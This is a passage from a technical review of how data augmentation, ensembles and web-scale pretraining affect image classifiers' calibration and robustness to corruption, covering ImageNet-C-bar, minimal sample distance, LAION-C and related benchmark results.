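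CutMix gives clearer evidence that calibration can improve without a gain in accuracy. Its classification error on corrupted images was 1.3 points higher than with standard training, but its calibration error was 3.4 points lower.

Mixup halved calibration error on corrupted images, to 11.4%, but more than doubled it on clean ones, to 13.9%. The error was lower on corrupted images than on clean ones, as one would expect if the networks were underconfident on clean images, because corruption lowers their accuracy towards their confidence.

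The later paper *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* reports better accuracy and calibration than AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C after adding wave patterns to AugMix's operations. However, wave patterns resemble some kinds of noise, so it is less clear that the noise corruptions in the test sets were unseen during training.

### Steady calibration on ImageNet-C

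Hendrycks and colleagues plotted calibration error on ImageNet against corruption severity, with clean images as severity zero. For AugMix combined with an ensemble, calibration error stayed roughly steady as severity rose, although classification error kept increasing. The model's confidence must therefore have fallen at about the same rate as its accuracy.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. The networks usually start from different random parameters, so they make different mistakes. If one of two networks gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, the ensemble's probability is 0.6. Corruption tends to increase such disagreement, which lowers the ensemble's confidence as errors become more common.

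Staying calibrated under corruption does not make a model's predictions more accurate. A model that has 40% confidence on severely corrupted images and classifies 40% of them correctly is still wrong on most of them. Its confidence is useful only if the surrounding system can act on it, for example by passing low-confidence images to a person.

### When ensembles and augmentation conflict

Ensembles and data augmentation each improve calibration, but Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that combining ensembles with Mixup can make it worse. Mixup's labels cause the problem. If Mixup blends 70% of a cat image with 30% of a dog image, the label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog, so the network learns to give less extreme probabilities. This helps a single overconfident network, but an ensemble already lowers confidence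 by averaging, and the two effects together can make the ensemble underconfident.

Suppose a hypothetical network is right on 95% of clean images and has an average confidence of 98%. Mixup might reduce its confidence to 93%, which is slightly too low. An ensemble of such networks might raise accuracy to 96% but cut confidence to 90%, widening the gap to six points. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared confidence with accuracy. Label smoothing, which moves some of each label's probability from the correct class to the others, also harmed the calibration of ensembles, especially at high strengths. This supports their explanation, because label smoothing softens labels without blending images.

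The table gives their ECE for ensembles of four separately trained Wide ResNets:

| Training of the members | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| Mixup | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| AugMix | 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| AugMix and Mixup | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

Mixup made the ensembles much worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on corrupted ones, where overconfidence is the main problem. The harm was much smaller on ImageNet, where Mixup raised an ensemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%. Wen and colleagues lowered the ECE to 1.5% by applying Mixup only to classes on which the model is currently overconfident.

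AugMix keeps the original label, so it does not soften labels as Mixup does. Wen and colleagues conclude that AugMix combines well with ensembles, and their plots show no underconfidence. Most results in their table support this, but on clean CIFAR-100 images AugMix raised the ensemble's ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%. They do not report AugMix on a single network, so the increase may come from AugMix itself rather than the combination. One possible cause is the consistency loss, which pulls the prediction for a clean image towards the less certain predictions for altered copies.

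*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (Stickland and Murray, 2020) compares a single ResNeXt with an ensemble, both trained with a modified version of AugMix. This version omits the consistency loss and, instead of blending each altered image with its original, uses the unaltered original one time in eight. Ensembling did not harm calibration in either case, as ECE fell from 7.4% to 5.0% on clean CIFAR-100 images and stayed at 1.2% on CIFAR-10.

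Their results on corrupted images also indicate that the consistency loss is not necessary for a large improvement in calibration. They used BatchEnsemble, a lightweight kind of ensemble whose members share most of their parameters. By itself it barely changed the ECE on CIFAR-10-C, from 13.5% to 13.2%, but adding the modified AugMix lowered it to 4.8%. On CIFAR-100-C, BatchEnsemble left the ECE at 19.9%, and adding the modified AugMix halved it.

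### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

AugMix still improves calibration under corruption in recent tests, though other augmentations often do better. In the bachelor's thesis *A Comparative Evaluation of Accuracy-Robustness Trade-offs in Modern Image Data Augmentation Methods*, Gong (2026) compared nine training methods on two sets of ordinary images and two of medical images, using a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B (a transformer). The figures below are average ECE on corrupted images, including those from PathMNIST, a set of tissue images.

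| Network and test images | Standard (%) | AugMix (%) | Mixup (%) | CutMix (%) | RandAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 21.8 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 13.7 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-18, PathMNIST | 35.1 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
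| ViT-B, PathMNIST | 25.0 | 12.2 | 14.6 | 43.8 | 17.7 |

AugMix beat standard training in all eight combinations of network and dataset that Gong tested, but it was the best calibrated method in only one, ViT-B on PathMNIST. Gong's thesis lists no consistency loss among its AugMix settings, so Gong may have tested only the image mixing. RandAugment's usual operations include changes to brightness and contrast, which overlap with the test corruptions.

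CutMix shows how much the calibration ranking depends on the data. With a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CutMix had almost the same accuracy as standard training (42.6% against 42.7%) but a much lower ECE (6.0% against 31.6%). On PathMNIST with a ViT-B, it was the worst calibrated of all nine methods. A developer can't safely choose an augmentation for medical images from its calibration on CIFAR.

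Natural changes in the data are a harder test than synthetic corruption. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on changes such as new hospital scanners and different regions, but did not test AugMix. Ensembles were better calibrated than their members on the changed data, whichever other calibration method was used. Training with label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions improved ensembles' raw probabilities on changed data but often worsened them on ordinary data. Wen and colleagues found the same trade-off with Mixup.

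Roschewitz and colleagues also tested ways to correct confidence after training. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers confidence without changing the predicted class. Developers normally fit the constant on ordinary validation images, so it may be too small for corrupted ones. Adding about a tenth as many unrelated texture images to the validation set made single models better calibrated on changed data, though sometimes worse on ordinary data. The added textures often made calibration worse for ensembles.

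After such corrections, no calibration-specific loss function consistently beat ordinary training. The same might be true of augmentations. If so, comparing uncorrected confidence would exaggerate the practical differences between them. Testing this would require applying the same correction to models trained with and without AugMix.

### Text classifiers

Few studies directly measure how back-translation affects calibration. Park and Caragea (2022), in *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models*, used it as a baseline for their own method. They translated training sentences from English to German and back, then fine-tuned BERT on three tasks. They tested each model on data from the same source as its training set and on data from a different source. The table gives the average ECE over five runs.

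| Task | Test data | Standard (%) | Back-translation (%) | Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | SNLI, same source | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| | MNLI, different source | 7.1 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| Do two texts mean the same? | QQP, same source | 2.7 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| | TwitterPPDB, different source | 8.5 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Which continuation is most plausible? | SWAG, same source | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
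| | HellaSWAG, different source | 12.6 | 22.7 | 10.9 |

Back-translation improved calibration on two of the three same-source tests and worsened it on all three tests with data from a different source. Only the increases in calibration error on QQP and HellaSWAG are clearly larger than the variation between runs. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so other differences in training could account for some of the changes. Accuracy fell on five of the six tests, by as much as 3.2 points on SWAG.

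None of these test sets contains deliberately added typos or other noise, so they don't show whether back-translation improves calibration on corrupted text. The image results are a poor guide, because mixup improved calibration on corrupted images but worsened it on two of the three text test sets drawn from a different source than the training data.

Mixup's effect on text also depends on how developers apply it. In the experiment above, it blended the numerical representations of words at BERT's input. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, blended representations of whole texts near the output of RoBERTa, a similar model. This lowered the ECE on all three of their datasets, for example from 4.1% to 3.6% on film reviews. Replacing words with synonyms and randomly inserting, swapping and deleting words lowered the ECE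 on film reviews to 3.0% and reduced accuracy by 0.1 points. Kim and colleagues tested only on data from the same source as the training set, and did not try back-translation.

In a companion study, *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, Park and Caragea (2022) found that temperature scaling removed most of the harm from Mixup. On MNLI, it reduced the Mixup model's ECE from 19.5% to 3.6%, the same as standard BERT's after scaling. Park and Caragea did not test whether it would also remove the harm from back-translation.

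Two other uses of translation have improved calibration in question answering, but neither tests back-translation as training data for a classifier. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) added one-way translations of English training examples into five languages. Calibration improved by almost 75%, even for languages outside those five. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (2021) used back-translated questions and passages to improve a separate model that estimates whether an answer is correct. The paraphrases were mostly close to the originals, but some introduced errors, such as changing "John Calvin" to "Jean Calvin".

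## Corruptions chosen to differ from ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to keep ImageNet-C a fair test of AugMix by removing training operations that overlap with the benchmark's corruptions, such as changes to brightness and contrast. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this is not enough. A training operation can work quite differently from a test corruption and still produce similar-looking images. A good score might then come from this resemblance, and the improvement could shrink or disappear on corruptions that look different.

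Their first example is motion blur. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of image operation, and overlaid randomly altered copies of each image as AugMix does. None of the networks trained on motion blur, but those trained on overlaid shifts, shears or rotations did much better on motion-blurred images than a network trained on clean ones. Posterising, solarising and evening out the brightness gave no improvement. Overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur, which probably explains why shifts helped.

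### Minimal sample distance

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues compare what alterations do to a network's internal features. Comparing pixels would be less useful, because two blurs can differ at every pixel and still look alike. They use a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with only the usual flips and crops, so that the features don't depend on the augmentations under study. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x). An alteration t then gets its own list, the average change it causes over a fixed sample of images:

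f(t) = average over x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

The minimal sample distance is the distance from the average corruption to the nearest sampled augmentation:

minimal sample distance = min over sampled a of ‖f(a) − average over c of f(c)‖

Here a is a randomly sampled augmentation, c is a random instance of the corruption, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance. The experiments used 100 images, 100 instances of each corruption and 100,000 sampled augmentations.

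Suppose the features have only two dimensions. Two instances of a blur have features (2, 4) and (4, 4), so the average for the blur is at (3, 4). The average for one type of noise is at (6, 1). A broad augmentation scheme gives three samples, at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (6, 0), while a narrow scheme gives two, at (3, 3) and (3, 5).

| Scheme | Corruption | Minimal sample distance | Distance between averages |
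|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Blur | 1 | 3 |
| Broad | Noise | 1 | 3 |
| Narrow | Blur | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow | Noise | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Both schemes have a sample at (3, 3), one unit from the average blur. The broad scheme also has a sample one unit from the noise, but the narrow scheme's nearest is √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 units away. If we measure the distance between averages instead, the narrow scheme matches the blur perfectly and the broad scheme is far from both corruptions, even though it has a sample close to each.

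Taking the minimum makes sense only if a network can learn from a few similar examples. Mintun and colleagues checked this by training on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the distance between averages grew steadily. But the error on impulse noise and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until the training mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

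### Distance and error across 512 schemes

Mintun and colleagues took nine of AugMix's basic operations, five geometric and four that change colours, and made a scheme from every subset, giving 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network with each scheme. For each CIFAR-10-C corruption, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the networks' errors with the schemes' minimal sample distances. The correlation is 1 if the schemes are in the same order by distance as by error, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

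The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types and highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features represent brightness poorly because it is a single property that already varies a lot between images. There was also little error to predict, since even the worst schemes had an error rate of only about 7.5% on brightened images.

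This correlation does not prove that resemblance lowers error. A scheme with more operations is more likely to produce a close match, but it is also more varied, and variety might help for other reasons. The motion-blur experiment is better evidence because each network trained on a single type of operation, and only the geometric types helped.

Individual operations also reduced the distance to some corruptions more than to others. Adding horizontal shifts brought a scheme much closer to motion blur but hardly any closer to impulse noise. Solarising did the opposite, which Mintun and colleagues attribute to the bright pixels that both solarising and impulse noise put into an image. This similarity could explain part of AugMix's large gains on noise in ImageNet-C.

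Some of the benefit may come from a fairly simple adjustment inside the network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using their average and spread. Mintun and colleagues took an ordinarily trained network and updated only these averages and spreads to fit each scheme's images. The network's error still correlated strongly with the distance, though less strongly than after full training.

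### Building a dissimilar test set

If much of the gain comes from augmentations resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C, augmented networks should do worse on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online. Each had ten severity levels, all mild enough for a person to interpret the image.

They then sampled 100,000 candidate test sets, each containing ten of the corruption types at five severities. They considered only candidates on which a standard network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this rule, the search would probably have favoured the harshest corruptions, since heavier damage tends to move an image further in feature space. For every candidate, they measured how far each new corruption was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. They ranked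 the corruption types by their average contribution to this distance and kept the top ten. Finally, they chose severities that brought the standard network's error as close as possible to its error on ImageNet-C.

The result is ImageNet-C-bar, usually written with a bar over the C. Its ten types are:

- blue noise, brown noise, Perlin noise and plasma noise
- single-frequency waves and concentric sine waves
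- checkerboards, sparkles and inverse sparkles
- caustic refraction, a distortion like that of rippling water

The same procedure produced CIFAR-10-C-bar, which shares five of these types and adds others such as lines, ripples and colour fringes.

Mintun and colleagues selected the corruptions using only a network trained with standard augmentation, and they fixed the method before looking at results for AugMix or competing methods, so they did not pick corruptions on which AugMix was known to fail. The choice of blue noise is still questionable because it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and they concede that its large distance from ImageNet-C may be a failure of their measure.

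### How much of the gain remained

The table gives raw error rates, not divided by AlexNet's error. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of each training image. The last column gives the share of the gain retained, calculated from the error columns.

| Dataset and training | Original corruptions (%) | Dissimilar corruptions (%) | Gain, original (points) | Gain, dissimilar (points) | Share retained |
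|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 27.0 | 27.1 | – | – | – |
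| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 80% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 33% |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 11.1 | 70% |

(The paper's main table prints the increase in AugMix's CIFAR-10 error as 5.9 points, but its error columns give 4.9, as does its appendix.)

AugMix and Patch Gaussian have nearly the same error on ImageNet-C, 49.2% and 49.3%. But on the dissimilar corruptions their errors differ by 4.2 points, and Patch Gaussian is barely better than standard training.

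The new corruptions do not seem harder in general. Mintun and colleagues matched the standard network's error and also tested five strong models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Three of them had a lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and the other two had a higher error, by at most 1.1 points.

The 60% retained share for AugMix may still be too high, because its improvement was very uneven. Its error on blue noise fell from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for almost half of its total gain on the new set, and most of the rest came from the two wave patterns. Across the other seven types the average gain was only about one point, and AugMix was slightly worse than standard training on brown noise and plasma noise. When Mintun and colleagues recalculated the averages without blue noise and checkerboards, the error was 57.4% for standard training, 57.2%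 for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix, which would cut AugMix's retained share to about 35%. Some of the remaining gain could also come from better general accuracy, since AugMix lowered clean ImageNet error by 1.5 points in the original experiments.

The CIFAR-10 result is more solid. AugMix lowered the error on nine of the ten new corruption types, including by 24 points on colour fringes and 13 on inverse sparkles. Patch Gaussian's gain came entirely from blue noise. Its average error on the other nine types was slightly higher than with standard training, and the error on colour fringes rose from 42.9% to 59.5%.

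### Breadth and a few similar samples

Mintun and colleagues draw a fairly hopeful conclusion from their results. A network learns to handle corruptions that merely resemble its training images, so one simple operation can help with several complicated corruptions. A scheme that varies images in many ways is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption, and two such schemes, AugMix and DeepAugment, kept more of their gains than Patch Gaussian did.

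Adding more operations could dilute the useful ones, so the researchers tested how often a network needs to see images similar to the test corruptions. They sampled 100,000 of AugMix's random alterations, ranked them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on fixed subsets, without the consistency loss. About 1,000 randomly chosen alterations worked as well as the roughly five million that a normal training run generates. When they chose the closest alterations instead, about 100 were enough to beat normal AugMix, but only by about one point, even though the network trained on nothing but the best matches. Choosing the most distant alterations made performance about five points worse.

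A few similar examples therefore seem to be enough, which leaves plenty of room in training for operations that resemble other corruptions. Picking alterations by their distance from the test set is useful only as an experiment, because a developer who did it to improve a score would be tailoring the training to the test set.

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) is a broader scheme. Like AugMix, it blends chains of operations with the original image, but its operations are random filters, smooth warps and colour changes, each as random as possible within limits on strength and smoothness. With a ResNet-50, PRIME had an average error of 45.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 51.7% for AugMix, even though PRIME was trained without the consistency loss in this test.

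Modas and colleagues suggest that their transformations improve the ImageNet-C score because they cover a larger range of corruptions. The improvement could equally occur because the transformations are more similar to the test corruptions, since random filters can blur an image and random colour changes can alter its brightness and contrast. A better ImageNet-C score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

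### The flat-minima explanation

Yoo and Yoon offer a rival explanation, arguing that copies close to the original image lead training towards flat, and therefore more robust, solutions. Their explanation does not depend on the copies resembling the test corruptions.

The argument starts from an equivalence between changing an input and changing a parameter. Take a "network" with one parameter θ = 2 that multiplies its input x = 3, giving an output of 6. Raising the input to 3.3 gives 6.6, and so does raising the parameter to 2.2. For a real network h, small changes have approximately linear effects:

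h(x + δ; θ) ≈ h(x; θ) + Jₓ δ

h(x; θ + Δ) ≈ h(x; θ) + J_θ Δ

The matrices Jₓ and J_θ give the rates at which the outputs change with the input and the parameters, respectively. An input change δ and a parameter change Δ have the same effect when Jₓ δ = J_θ Δ. If the loss is low for every small change to the input, it must also be low for a corresponding range of small changes to the parameters, so the solution is flat.

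Yoo and Yoon then derive an upper bound on the error under new conditions. Roughly, it has three parts:

error on new data < loss on augmented training data + ½ × (difference between original and new data) + a complexity term

A flatter solution reduces the bound's complexity term. The middle term is the same for every augmentation, so the bound doesn't explain why one augmentation should help more with blur and another with checkerboards. AugMix's results range from a 25-point gain on blue noise to a small loss on brown noise, and this variation is easier to explain by how closely its augmentations resemble each corruption.

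The experiments only partly support the flat-minima account. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the three augmentations that produce nearby copies (AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix) led to flatter solutions by all three measures and lowered the error on corrupted images. DeepAugment and StyleAugment, which restyles images at random, produced almost no nearby copies, and neither was more than trivially better than standard training on CIFAR-10-C.

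DeepAugment's failure there may have another cause, however. It raised clean error from 9.8% to 19.1%, so the network was worse at recognising small images, even uncorrupted ones. Its error on corrupted images rose much less, from 30.5% to 31.9%, so the gap between clean and corrupted error narrowed from 20.8 points to 12.8.

On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produced nearby copies about equally often, with 3.2% and 3.1% of copies within the largest distance that Yoo and Yoon list. Of the two, only DeepAugment lowered ImageNet-C error by more than a trivial amount. AugMix also made the solution hardly any flatter, so flatness might still matter for robustness. But producing copies near the original evidently does not guarantee either flatness or robustness.

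Yoo and Yoon also report results on CIFAR-10-C-bar, where error fell from 8.1% with standard training to 1.7% with AugMix. These figures are hard to interpret because the same standard network apparently did worse on unaltered test images, with 9.8% error. Mintun and colleagues also measured a much higher error, 27.1%, for standard training on the set of the same name. The two tests must differ in some way, so retained shares calculated from the two papers would not be comparable.

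### Stylized synthetic images on both sets

Siedel and colleagues tested a more elaborate augmentation on both sets of corruptions in December 2025. It mixes real training images with artificial ones from a diffusion model (an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step). A second network then repaints some of the images in the style of one of 1,000 paintings. For the repainting, it rescales an image's internal features c to have the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's features s:

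restyled features = σ(s) × (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

Restyling changes textures and colours but mostly preserves shapes. The idea is that artificial images often have good shapes but slightly unrealistic textures, which restyling replaces. The restyled images score much worse on a common measure of image quality, but they were better for training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was highest when the method restyled 40% of the artificial images. The full method also applies TrivialAugment.

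The table shows error on the original 15 corruption types and on the dissimilar set. Random Erasing overwrites a random rectangle in each training image. Each figure comes from the best of three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10: original / dissimilar (%) | CIFAR-100: original / dissimilar (%) | TinyImageNet: original / dissimilar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.5 / 29.5 | 51.9 / 53.3 | 75.3 / 69.0 |
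| Random Erasing | 27.1 / 21.6 | 51.2 / 47.7 | 73.6 / 67.9 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 25.4 / 19.7 | 47.0 / 41.9 | 69.7 / 61.8 |
| AugMix | 13.4 / 17.5 | 37.0 / 41.7 | 63.9 / 66.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 12.9 / 15.7 | 35.0 / 41.4 | 60.4 / 62.6 |
| Artificial images only added | 27.2 / 25.2 | 48.9 / 50.1 | 66.6 / 60.1 |
| Stylized synthetic method | 8.7 / 13.9 | 28.9 / 38.4 | 50.7 / 55.3 |

The stylized method had the lowest error in every column. It retained 79% of its gain on CIFAR-10, 65% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on TinyImageNet. AugMix retained 80%, 78% and 26%. On TinyImageNet, AugMix gained 11.5 points on the original corruptions but only 3 on the dissimilar ones, so the CIFAR results may not hold for more varied images.

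On TinyImageNet, much of the stylized method's gain comes from better recognition in general. Adding the artificial images alone cut clean error by 11.4 points, perhaps because their generator was trained on the much larger ImageNet. Comparing the full method with the version that only adds artificial images isolates the combined effect of restyling and TrivialAugment. Clean error was almost the same for both versions. The full method was 15.8 points better on the original corruptions but only 4.8 points better on the dissimilar ones, so it retained about 31% of its advantage.

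Random Erasing shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10. It gained 1.3 points on the original corruptions and 7.9 on the dissimilar ones, about six times as much. Resemblance may again be the reason, since the dissimilar set includes lines, checkerboards and sparkles that hide parts of the image, as erasing does. ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar are therefore not neutral measures of robustness to every possible corruption, because they also favour some augmentations, though different ones from those the original benchmarks favour.

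Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruption types the way researchers normally split images, with one group for developing a method and a dissimilar group held back for the final test. The four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich provided for tuning are poorly suited to this because they look too much like the 15 in the test.

### A smaller gain that carried over

In the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, AugMix helped at least as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C. It lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar (from 79.4% to 74.8%). TrivialAugment lowered it by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but only 3.9 on ImageNet-C-bar, while Mixup lowered it by 5.0 and 8.0. The gains are only roughly comparable between the two sets, because they are small and AlexNet's errors differ from one set to the other.

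Yang and colleagues' method is a more typical case. It modifies the network instead of augmenting the data. Early in training, it selects filters in the network's first stage whose outputs change little when an image is corrupted, and builds new filters by flipping and rearranging them. Adding it to AugMix further lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C, from 72.8% to 68.1%, but raised it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8% to 75.4%.

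## Web-scale models and natural changes in images

Training on web images that contain a corruption can prepare a network for it, much as training with a similar augmentation does. ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs, so blur and noise were largely new to the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested. Since then, many developers have switched to collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images gathered automatically from the web. Models trained on these collections have already seen most of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

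### How familiar is ImageNet-C?

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images for all four corruption groups. The search does not show how common such images are.

They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features that a network computes for them. With μ for a set's average features and Σ for their covariance:

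FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the means are 5 and 2 and the standard deviations are 3 and 1, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from LAION-C, the new benchmark that Li and colleagues built from more artificial distortions. Some of the distance to ImageNet-C may come from subject matter. Measuring the distance from LAION to clean ImageNet photographs would show how much the corruptions add.

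Recent models' average accuracy on ImageNet-C also stayed near or above 60%, with little decline as severity rose, while their accuracy on LAION-C fell steeply. Li and colleagues treat this as further evidence that LAION-C is less familiar. However, a distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar, and they tuned the strongest level of each one until either people or a mid-sized transformer could only guess. The two benchmarks also rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs had the same order on both.

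CLIP, a widely used kind of model that learns to match images with captions, still does badly on some corruptions despite exposure to corruptions in training. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that one version was 37.9% accurate on CIFAR-10-C images with the strongest Gaussian noise. *Uniformity First* (2025) found that a CLIP model trained on LAION was vulnerable to the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and that naming the corruption in the text prompt did not restore the lost accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture, trained on different sets of web images. Their results on ImageNet-C differed more as the corruptions became more severe, and careful selection of the data mattered more than volume.

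### Retraining without the familiar images

The best way to test whether exposure explains the high scores is to remove the familiar images from the training data and retrain the model. Researchers have done this for artistic styles, but not for blur or noise.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues trained CLIP on about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. This removed 8.3 million images in total. When they retrained CLIP on the remaining data, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%,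 so close matches explained only about a seventh of CLIP's advantage.

That experiment left many other sketches in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions such as paintings and drawings, and found that at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned training set, about 12 million images, were renditions. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Training on sketches of other things therefore seems to help a model recognise new sketches, even without close copies. The same is plausible for blur and noise, since Mintun and colleagues found that a network needs only a few examples similar to a corruption to do better on it.

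### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C's distortions to be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping figures.
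- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities. The test images belong to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. "Best model" is the highest score among the models with published results for each distortion. ViT-H is a large transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images.

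| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-H (%) | ViT-H, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
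| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The best person beat the best model on mosaics and was practically level with it on glitched images. The best model led on the other four distortions, by as much as 41 points on geometric shapes. The best single model, EVA, averaged 67.5% across all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since overtaken by much stronger models, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%.

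The comparison with the best person somewhat favours the models. Each participant apparently saw only two distortions, so the comparison for each distortion is between the best of about six people and the best of a much larger group of models.

The models also seem to solve the task differently from people, since their mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, so a model may be recognising the background instead. EVA learned during pretraining to fill in hidden parts of images, which may have prepared it for stickers and shapes. Even distortions that are rare on the web may therefore resemble something in a model's training.

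### Fine-tuning on the distortions

Low scores could mean that the distortions destroy the information needed to classify an image. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images altered with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed, falling from 99.8% to 99.2%. (The paper's breakdown by intensity implies different starting scores for shapes and stickers, about 12% and 45%, so the size of those two gains is uncertain.)

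Most of the images are therefore solvable, and training on the tested distortions works well even for a model pretrained on billions of images. But the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carries over from one distortion to another, because all six were used in both training and testing. A researcher could find out by fine-tuning on five distortions and testing on the sixth.

### The dispute over natural changes

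Two papers from 2020 reached conflicting conclusions about whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural changes in images.

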